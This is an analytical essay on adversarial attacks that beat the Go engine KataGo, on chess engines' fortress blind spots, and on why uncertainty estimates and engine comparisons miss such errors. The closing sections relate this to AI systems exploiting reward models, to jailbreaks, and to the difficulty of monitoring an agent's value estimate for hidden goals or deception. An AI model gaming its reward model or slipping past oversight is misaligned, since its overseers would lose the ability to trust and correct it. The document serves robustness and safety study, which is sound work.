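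This method would probably miss the loop error, because the examiner is also KataGo. If an added stone closed a ring without changing who was winning, an examiner that misreads loops would still give a very different estimate of the chance of winning. The method would then treat the stone as relevant and discard the pair. KataGo usually lost to the cyclic adversary even with 4,096 visits per move, so 800 visits would seldom prevent this misreading.

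### Scores that stop rising

In chess, the way a score changes as the search gets deeper can point to a fortress. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) starts from the observation that scores in won positions tend to rise with depth, because a deeper search covers more of the progress towards checkmate. In a fortress, the stronger side can't make progress, so the score should stay high but stop rising. Several moves should also get almost the same score, since none of them brings a win closer.

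They tested this on 12 fortresses from a well-known endgame manual, using two of the best engines of the time, Rybka and Houdini. The engines searched from 2 to 20 half-moves ahead. Both engines' scores levelled off at some depth in all 12 positions, apart from slight oscillations in Houdini's. In one fortress with a queen against a bishop, Rybka's score stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth.

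The experiment shows that scores level off in fortresses, but it didn't include a comparable set of won positions, so it doesn't show how often a level score means a fortress. Guid and Bratko describe two positions where the score stays level even though there is no fortress. In one, White can break through by giving up two of its three remaining pawns. Rybka's scores for its preferred moves stayed level up to a search depth of 20 half-moves, and with normal settings it didn't choose the winning move even at 30. When they made it score every legal move exactly, the winning move scored highest at a depth of 17. They therefore suggest checking every move for a score that keeps rising, even if it starts low.

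The other case is an elementary win, king and rook against a bare king. An older version of Rybka scored every won position in this ending at 4.92 once it searched at least four half-moves ahead. In 100 games from positions where checkmate was 16 moves away, it won every game when it searched two half-moves ahead, but failed to win 19 within the fifty-move limit when it searched ten. The positions were all won, so the constant score reflected a fault in the engine.

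Scores can also move a little in a real fortress. In the forum thread *Endgame fortress handling*, a member points out that scores change with the mobility of the pieces, and suggests treating any rise of less than half a pawn as no progress. A wider margin identifies more fortresses but also mislabels more won positions as fortresses.

The test gives mixed results on the April 2025 game between Stockfish and Leela. After the queen sacrifice, Leela's score barely rose as it searched further, which fits the pattern. But just before White's knight move, the score from Promenade, the modified Stockfish, kept climbing. The test would have suggested that White was making progress, even though the line Promenade recommended led straight into the fortress.

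Checking whether a reading stays level as the search deepens suits scores in pawns, which can keep rising. A probability can't go above 100%, so a correct reading of 99% also stays level. KataGo's incorrect readings of loops stayed level too, so this test can't distinguish them from correct ones.

False alarms matter a great deal when errors are rare. Suppose an engine misreads one position in 100,000, and a warning sign flags 90% of those positions and 1% of the others. Among ten million positions, it would flag 90 of the 100 that the engine misread and about 100,000 that it read correctly. Fewer than one warning in a thousand would be correct.

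### Can a network predict its own errors?

KataGo's network predicts how uncertain its own evaluation is. Docs.rs' *katago-analysis 0.1.2*, the documentation for a library that reads KataGo's analysis, lists a "short-term winrate uncertainty prediction" alongside the ordinary evaluation. The network learns to make this prediction from self-play, by comparing its estimates with how the evaluation changes over the next few turns. It should predict a high error in the middle of a ko fight and a low one in a quiet endgame.

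KataGo's prediction of its own short-term error would probably give little warning of the cyclic attack, even if it were perfectly accurate. KataGo's reading hardly changes until shortly before the capture, so its short-term error is close to zero for most of the game, and an accurate prediction would be too.

KataGo's predicted error is also learned from the same games as its reading. If neither copy of KataGo attacks a vulnerable loop of stones in self-play, the reading stays at 99%, and the network learns to predict a small error for such positions. On a board unlike any in training, both the reading and the predicted error are extrapolations, and nothing in the training ensures that the predicted error will be high.

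*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) separates aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that more data would not remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. In the earlier example of two bent coins, almost all the uncertainty about the coin tossed ten thousand times is aleatoric, while the untossed coin has a lot of epistemic uncertainty. KataGo learns to predict changes that occur in its training games, which is closer to estimating aleatoric uncertainty. A reading of an unfamiliar loop should come with a warning about epistemic uncertainty.

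Nobody appears to have published measurements of KataGo's predicted error on loops. The experiment would be fairly easy, since Wang and colleagues have released many of the adversary's games. Researchers could record the predicted error at every move, then check whether it rises before the losing mistake and how often it rises that much in ordinary games.

In *Belief-Guided Decision Making with Uncertainty Gating in the Game of Go*, Yaghoubi, Bastanfard and colleagues (2026) give a Go network a separate "belief" output, meant to judge how stable a position is and to suppress moves that the policy head favours too strongly. They report that the network chose better moves when the error of this output was lower, and that it made 30% fewer blunders in the endgame. This is weak evidence that belief error can warn of a wrong reading, because a difficult position could raise both the belief error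 and the number of bad moves. The researchers also didn't test loops or other rare positions. Their training data include games continued by KataGo, so the new output could learn KataGo's mistakes.

*Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* measures uncertainty from results instead. Its "label change rate" is based on how the winner varies when an engine plays on from the same position more than once, and self-play then explores the most uncertain positions further. The measure is meant to make training more efficient, and it can miss confident errors if used as a warning sign. If the engine wins a share *p* of the games from a position, two independent games have different winners with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If neither copy of the engine attacks a vulnerable loop, *p* is close to 1 and the rate is close to zero.

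Flagging boards that look unlike the training data, without using the engine's estimates, is also unreliable, because almost every position after the opening is new and KataGo reads most of them well. A closed loop and a broken one can differ by a single stone, so a general measure of similarity would rate them about equally familiar. The channels in KataGo's network that respond to a closed loop might be a better warning sign, but researchers found them only because they already knew about loops.

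### Asking another engine

If two networks give very different readings of the same position, at least one of them is wrong. Comparing them is less useful the more errors they share. Suppose each network misreads one position in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both misread the same position only once in a million, and the comparison exposes 99.9% of each network's errors. If they share 90% of their errors, it exposes only 10%.

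In chess, comparing two engines' evaluations can expose a misjudged fortress. Leela's network rated one fortress as a probable draw while Stockfish scored it as a certain win, and a person who saw both evaluations would have had good reason to look more closely. But Stockfish's network was trained partly on Leela's evaluations, which makes shared errors more likely.

In Go, comparing engines would often have given false reassurance about loops, because KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all misjudge them. Tseng and colleagues report the same error in the commercial engine Golaxy and in their own transformer. Networks trained separately, or even designed differently, can therefore make the same mistakes.

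Comparing engines trained on different data can help more. A version of KataGo that has trained on loops evaluates many of them differently from an older version, so a program could find those positions by comparing the two. This comparison could not have revealed the problem originally, because the newer version was trained on loops only after people knew about them.

Early snapshots of an engine are another possible source of differing evaluations. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on the latest KataGo network also worked well against a snapshot from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. Attacks on that early snapshot didn't work well against the later networks. Early snapshots therefore seem to have weaknesses of their own, but they also play much worse. Their evaluations would differ from the latest network's on many ordinary positions,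 usually because the snapshot was wrong.

### Searching for errors with an adversary

All of these signs depend on someone choosing the positions or on a rule for altering them, whereas a trained adversary finds positions on its own. Go players had used KataGo to practise and analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the passing or cyclic weaknesses before their adversaries did. A trained adversary also found the gift attack.

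The adversary's value head offers a useful second opinion because its training data differ from the victim's and include the positions that the victim misjudges. In the passing attack, it predicted the final score far more accurately than KataGo did. However, it is likely to be reliable only on the kind of position that its adversary creates.

Training rewards an adversary only for winning, so it gives no incentive to find a second weakness once one works. The cyclic attack appeared only after the researchers had blocked the passing attack. An adversary also finds only errors that decide games and that it can reach by legal play against the victim. Lan and colleagues' altered positions include pointless moves that KataGo would hardly ever choose, so an adversary might never reach them.

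A change to self-play can also find some of these errors without a separate opponent. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a search for chess engines that favours moves leading to positions the network badly misjudges, even when other moves are objectively better. The resulting games contain more of these positions, so the next round of training can correct the network's errors. In one example, an ordinary search avoided a tricky position, while the new search played into it, and one move later the network's evaluation was close to the correct value. Errors that disappear this quickly are the easiest to find with this method, but in the cyclic attack the network's reading can stay wrong for much longer.

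A failed attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one. An engine's exploitability is how much the best possible opponent would gain against it, compared with the result of perfect play. An adversary that wins gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the best opponent would do at least as well, but a failed attack gives no upper bound, since a better adversary may exist.

Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the versions of KataGo they trained against, and after any of those rounds the researchers could have concluded that the defence had worked. But the ninth adversary later beat all of those versions, even when KataGo searched deeply. The researchers think the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

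More test games can't settle the question either. The gift adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, which puts its true win rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. But that bound applies only to that adversary, and another one, which built large loops, won most of its games against the same network.

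## Do errors on such rare positions matter?

No test can rule out further weaknesses in KataGo, but a weakness that never comes up in a game does no harm. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu estimates that fewer than one natural game in a thousand contains a large loop of stones that could be in danger. In top professional play, a notable case appears only every few years, and commentators usually treat it as news. People who use KataGo to review ordinary games will therefore hardly ever see it misjudge a loop. The researchers who attacked KataGo reply that it shouldn't be judged by ordinary games.

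### When something searches for the errors

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a post about the cyclic attack from the research organisation FAR AI, argues that worst-case reliability lags behind average ability. Many people had expected exploitable weaknesses to disappear as systems became more capable, and earlier evidence couldn't settle whether they would. Tseng and colleagues mention a 2020 experiment by Gleave and others, in which adversaries beat simulated humanoids in a two-player game. The humanoids played below human level, so they might have lost through lack of skill, which can't explain the defeats of a superhuman engine like KataGo.

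Whether the rarity of errors gives any protection depends on how the positions are chosen. Suppose a program chooses one of 100,000 plans, using an evaluator that estimates each plan's chance of success. No plan has a true chance above 90%, and the evaluator is right about all of them except ten hopeless ones, which it puts at 99%. Picking at random would select one of these ten once in 10,000 tries on average, but picking the highest estimate selects one every time, even if the program wasn't designed to exploit the errors and has no information about them.

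Self-play partly hides this effect in Go. If KataGo wrongly evaluates a position as won for Black, then in self-play Black's search heads towards it, but White's search steers away. An adversary playing White that evaluates the position correctly has no reason to avoid it, and KataGo, playing Black, helps it reach the position.

This argument is sound, but it applies only where something makes the positions that cause these errors more likely to arise. Nothing does so when a player uses a network to review a club game. On a public server, however, opponents try to beat a bot by any legal means, so the same network is at risk in every game.

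### Access to a frozen engine

Defenders of KataGo object that the adversary had the unusual advantages of unlimited queries to KataGo's network and an opponent that never changed. One commenter on the essay called its title misleading because a program had found the strategy, using 7% to 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and people had only carried it out.

The essay's author compared this to ordinary preparation, arguing that a chess player who used a computer to find a refutation of one of Magnus Carlsen's openings, then beat him with it, would still get credit for the win. The commenter replied that it would be borderline whether someone had really beaten Carlsen if they had found his weakness by querying a simulation of him millions of times.

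This exchange is about who deserves credit for finding the fault, which KataGo has either way. The access mattered much more for discovering the attack than for using it. Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo without computer help, and the attack also works on Leela Zero and FineArt, which the adversary never queried in training. A frozen opponent is realistic because anyone can download a KataGo network, which stays the same until the user installs a newer one.

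The objection shows that the win rates are a poor measure of risk in other settings. A person who lost to the same trick twice would start to look out for it, whereas a fixed network can repeat the mistake in a thousand games. The effort an attack takes also matters. Two of the measures in Tseng and colleagues' definition of robustness are how much computation an attacker needs to train a winning adversary and how efficiently the engine can overcome its weaknesses by searching longer. KataGo does badly on both against loops, since attackers could beat it with a small fraction of its training computation and millions of visits per move didn't make it safe.

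### Do people have blind spots too?

People misjudge positions, but nobody has searched for their blind spots in a comparable way. The cyclic adversary trained on about a million games, and a professional who played eight one-hour games a day would need more than 340 years to play that many. The simulation of Carlsen is only a thought experiment, so it can't show that a similar search would find a similar weakness in a person.

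Against the best possible opponent, people do no better than KataGo in even games, because KataGo already beats them almost every time. Handicap games are a better comparison. Pelrine beat a customised KataGo that started with nine handicap stones. Wang and colleagues would expect a professional with that advantage to beat anyone. If they are right, KataGo's worst case is far worse than a professional's. Their estimate is plausible, but nobody has tested it with an opponent trained to exploit a particular professional.

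Tseng and colleagues avoid the need for such a test by asking whether an engine makes losing mistakes that people would not. This standard doesn't count the mistakes that people make and the engine would not. KataGo could correct far more human mistakes than people could correct of KataGo's, so failing the standard doesn't make it a worse judge of Go overall. Replacing a human judge with KataGo would remove many errors and add a few new ones.

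The new errors may be hard to notice because people have learned to trust strong engines. In its report on Shin Jin-seo's second game against KataGo, 羊城晚报 observes that when an AI ignores a group that isn't yet safe, the opponent can be almost certain that the AI has a reply ready. Strong players therefore try to avoid fighting it. This is sensible in ordinary games, but in the cyclic attack KataGo ignores its group without having a reply ready. An opponent who trusted KataGo's judgement might leave the group alone and lose a game they could have won.

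### May KataGo be called superhuman?

The researchers were at first cautious about calling KataGo superhuman. An earlier version of their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, described the passing attack and called KataGo "near-superhuman" at the amount of search where the adversary still won more than half of the games. They put "superhuman" in the title once they had an attack that worked against much deeper search. That result supported using the word for KataGo, but also led people to ask whether it was accurate.

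The essay originally described Go as having been "unsolved". Its author had often heard people in AI call a game solved once programs played it better than any human. Readers objected that a game is solved only when its result with perfect play is known, which has never been true of full-size Go. The author then retitled the essay to claim that there are probably no superhuman Go AIs.

That claim is also too strong if "superhuman" refers to ordinary results. Even with a two-stone handicap, Shin lost one of the three games in Seoul. According to 观察者网, the deciding game had no fierce fighting in the middle of the board, and Shin planned to avoid battles and secure territory. Those are tactics for protecting a lead against a stronger player.

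Elo ratings can't show whether these errors matter, because they assign each player a single number. A 97% score corresponds to a lead of about 600 points. If KataGo with deep search is at least 600 points above the best human, the adversary that beats it should be at least 1,200 points above the best human. The best human would then score about one point in a thousand games against the adversary. But a novice beat the adversary easily, which *Human games* takes as confirmation that the adversary isn't generally capable. KataGo beats people, the adversary beats KataGo, and people beat the adversary, so no set of three ratings can fit the results.

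In a comment, Wang's team made the same calculation for ELF OpenGo, which the adversary beat in 3.5% of games. A player who won that often against the top-ranked human would be among the 250 best players in the world.

Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, first published in July 2024, quoted both sides on this question. Adam Gleave, who led the research, said his team had started to use the phrase "typically superhuman". Wu called strong Go engines "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". These descriptions largely agree, and both fit the evidence. The word "superhuman" alone does not imply that an engine judges every position better than a person does.

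### Dominance without general understanding

Fortresses in chess support a different argument, that an engine can dominate people even if it misjudges some positions that they judge correctly. A beginner can see that neither side can break through in some of these blocked positions, while Stockfish may score them as won. Yet Stockfish is rated about 800 points above the highest rating any human has reached. If the two scales were comparable, the best human in history would score about one point in a hundred games against it. The same argument applied to AI in general is that a system's silly mistakes don't prove that people could beat it when the outcome matters.

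This holds as long as opponents can't make much use of the mistakes. A human rarely gets the chance to build a fortress against Stockfish, because the engine usually wins first, and a successful fortress earns only a draw. KataGo seemed just as dominant until 2022, but its opponents could create positions it misjudged in almost every game, and misjudging a single loop of stones could lose it the game. Its record against ordinary opponents did not show this difference.

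### One fault or many?

The errors could also matter for what they show about how networks learn. The essay's author had been certain that AlphaGo and its successors had learned the basic concepts of Go, such as liberties and living groups, because the game has so few of them. KataGo had instead learned something similar that gave the right answer in nearly all natural games. The author considers this evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different learners tend to arrive at the same basic concepts.

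The faulty count of liberties shows that excellent play is weak evidence that a network has learned the same concept as a person. If two concepts agree in 99.9% of games, ordinary results hardly distinguish them. But one case can't refute a general hypothesis, and the faulty count is still close to the real concept.

According to the essay, KataGo might have one or two bugs that further training could fix, or so many errors that a new adversary would always find another. Later results fall in between. Training didn't fix the fault with loops, but nearly all of the new attacks that worked against deep search exploited that same fault. The passing and gift attacks exploited other faults, and both became less effective as KataGo searched more. So far, this looks like one broad fault and a few shallow ones. However, adversaries tend to stop exploring once they have a winning method, so other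 deep faults may exist.

### Evaluators outside games

The researchers also apply their results to AI in general. According to the 2023 FAR AI post, a system trained with a reward model, a network that has learned to score the system's answers, can earn high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of doing the task. Tseng and colleagues add that Go ought to be an easy case for defence, because the engines far surpass people, an opponent can only make legal moves, and a better defence need not make an engine weaker in other games. Gleave told Scientific American that if researchers can't fix the problem in Go, there is little near-term prospect of fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that make chatbots ignore their safety training. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, called the study some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models behave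 reliably as intended.

The analogy is a reason to expect other learned evaluators to have exploitable errors, but it is little evidence of how often or how easily anyone could exploit them. Go has fixed rules and an exact final result, which can show that a 99% reading was wrong. A chatbot's answer often has no such result, so an evaluator's errors are harder to identify and correct. The adversary in Go also had a single fixed opponent, whereas developers can retrain a reward model, compare it with human judgements or stop training when the two diverge. But Go may not be easier to defend in every respect. A long game gives an adversary more than a hundred moves to prepare one trap, and the nine rounds of defensive training made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go.

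### A wrong prediction or a wrong goal?

An engine can lose a won game because it mispredicts the result or because its goal is something other than winning. "Goal" here means the quantity that the engine's search is designed to maximise, which for KataGo is mainly its chance of winning.

One way to separate the two explanations is to improve the prediction without changing the goal and see whether the moves change. Wang and colleagues in effect did this with ten games KataGo had lost. They gave it half a million visits at its last chance to win each game, and it found a winning move in eight. The extra visits changed KataGo's estimates but not its goal. If its goal had been something other than winning, better estimates would have helped it achieve that goal, with no reason for it to switch to winning moves. The cyclic attack therefore exposes a wrong prediction.

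The passing attack is harder to interpret without search. When KataGo passed, it had lost under the computer rules but would have won under human ones. Its estimated chance of winning, more than 99.5%, could be a false prediction under the computer rules or a true one under human rules, and its moves are consistent with both. Its training favours the first interpretation, because the value head had learned from results under these computer rules at least as often as under any others. KataGo also stopped passing once it searched far enough to apply the rules to the finished game.

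### Reading an agent's value estimate

The same ambiguity affects anyone who hopes to learn what an agent wants by reading its internal value estimate. In general, such an estimate combines predictions and preferences:

*V*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *s*) *U*(*o*)

Here *P*(*o* | *s*) is the probability that the agent gives to outcome *o* from situation *s*, and *U*(*o*) is how much that outcome counts towards its goal. The estimate alone doesn't reveal how much of it comes from each part. Suppose two agents face a position in which the true chance of winning is 1%:

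| Agent | Worth of a win | Worth of a loss | Predicted chance of winning | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims to win, predicts wrongly | 1 | 0 | 99% | 0.99 |
| Aims to lose, predicts correctly | 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.99 |

An observer who saw only the last column couldn't tell these agents apart. Showing the agents finished games should help, because the result is then certain and the estimate depends only on the agent's goal. The agent that aims to win should value a finished loss at 0, and the agent that aims to lose should value it at 1. But this check also works only if the network evaluates the finished game correctly. In the passing attack, KataGo estimated that it was nearly certain to win when one more pass would make it lose. An observer who didn't know its training target could easily have mistaken that error for a strange preference.

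People know what KataGo's estimate is trained to predict, so the estimate can be read as a prediction. Read that way, it explains KataGo's behaviour well, including its failure to defend the loop. A false prediction can explain a move as well as a true one, provided the engine used it to choose that move. KataGo searches before it moves, so the estimate behind a move may differ from the network's initial estimate.

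The estimate is much less useful as an alarm. A supervisor who planned to step in when KataGo's estimate favored its opponent would typically have waited until a move or two before the capture, when nothing could save the group. The earlier 99% estimate would not have been evidence of deception either, since KataGo's moves were consistent with it. To learn sooner that KataGo was going to lose, the supervisor would have needed another source, such as a person who could count the loop's liberties.
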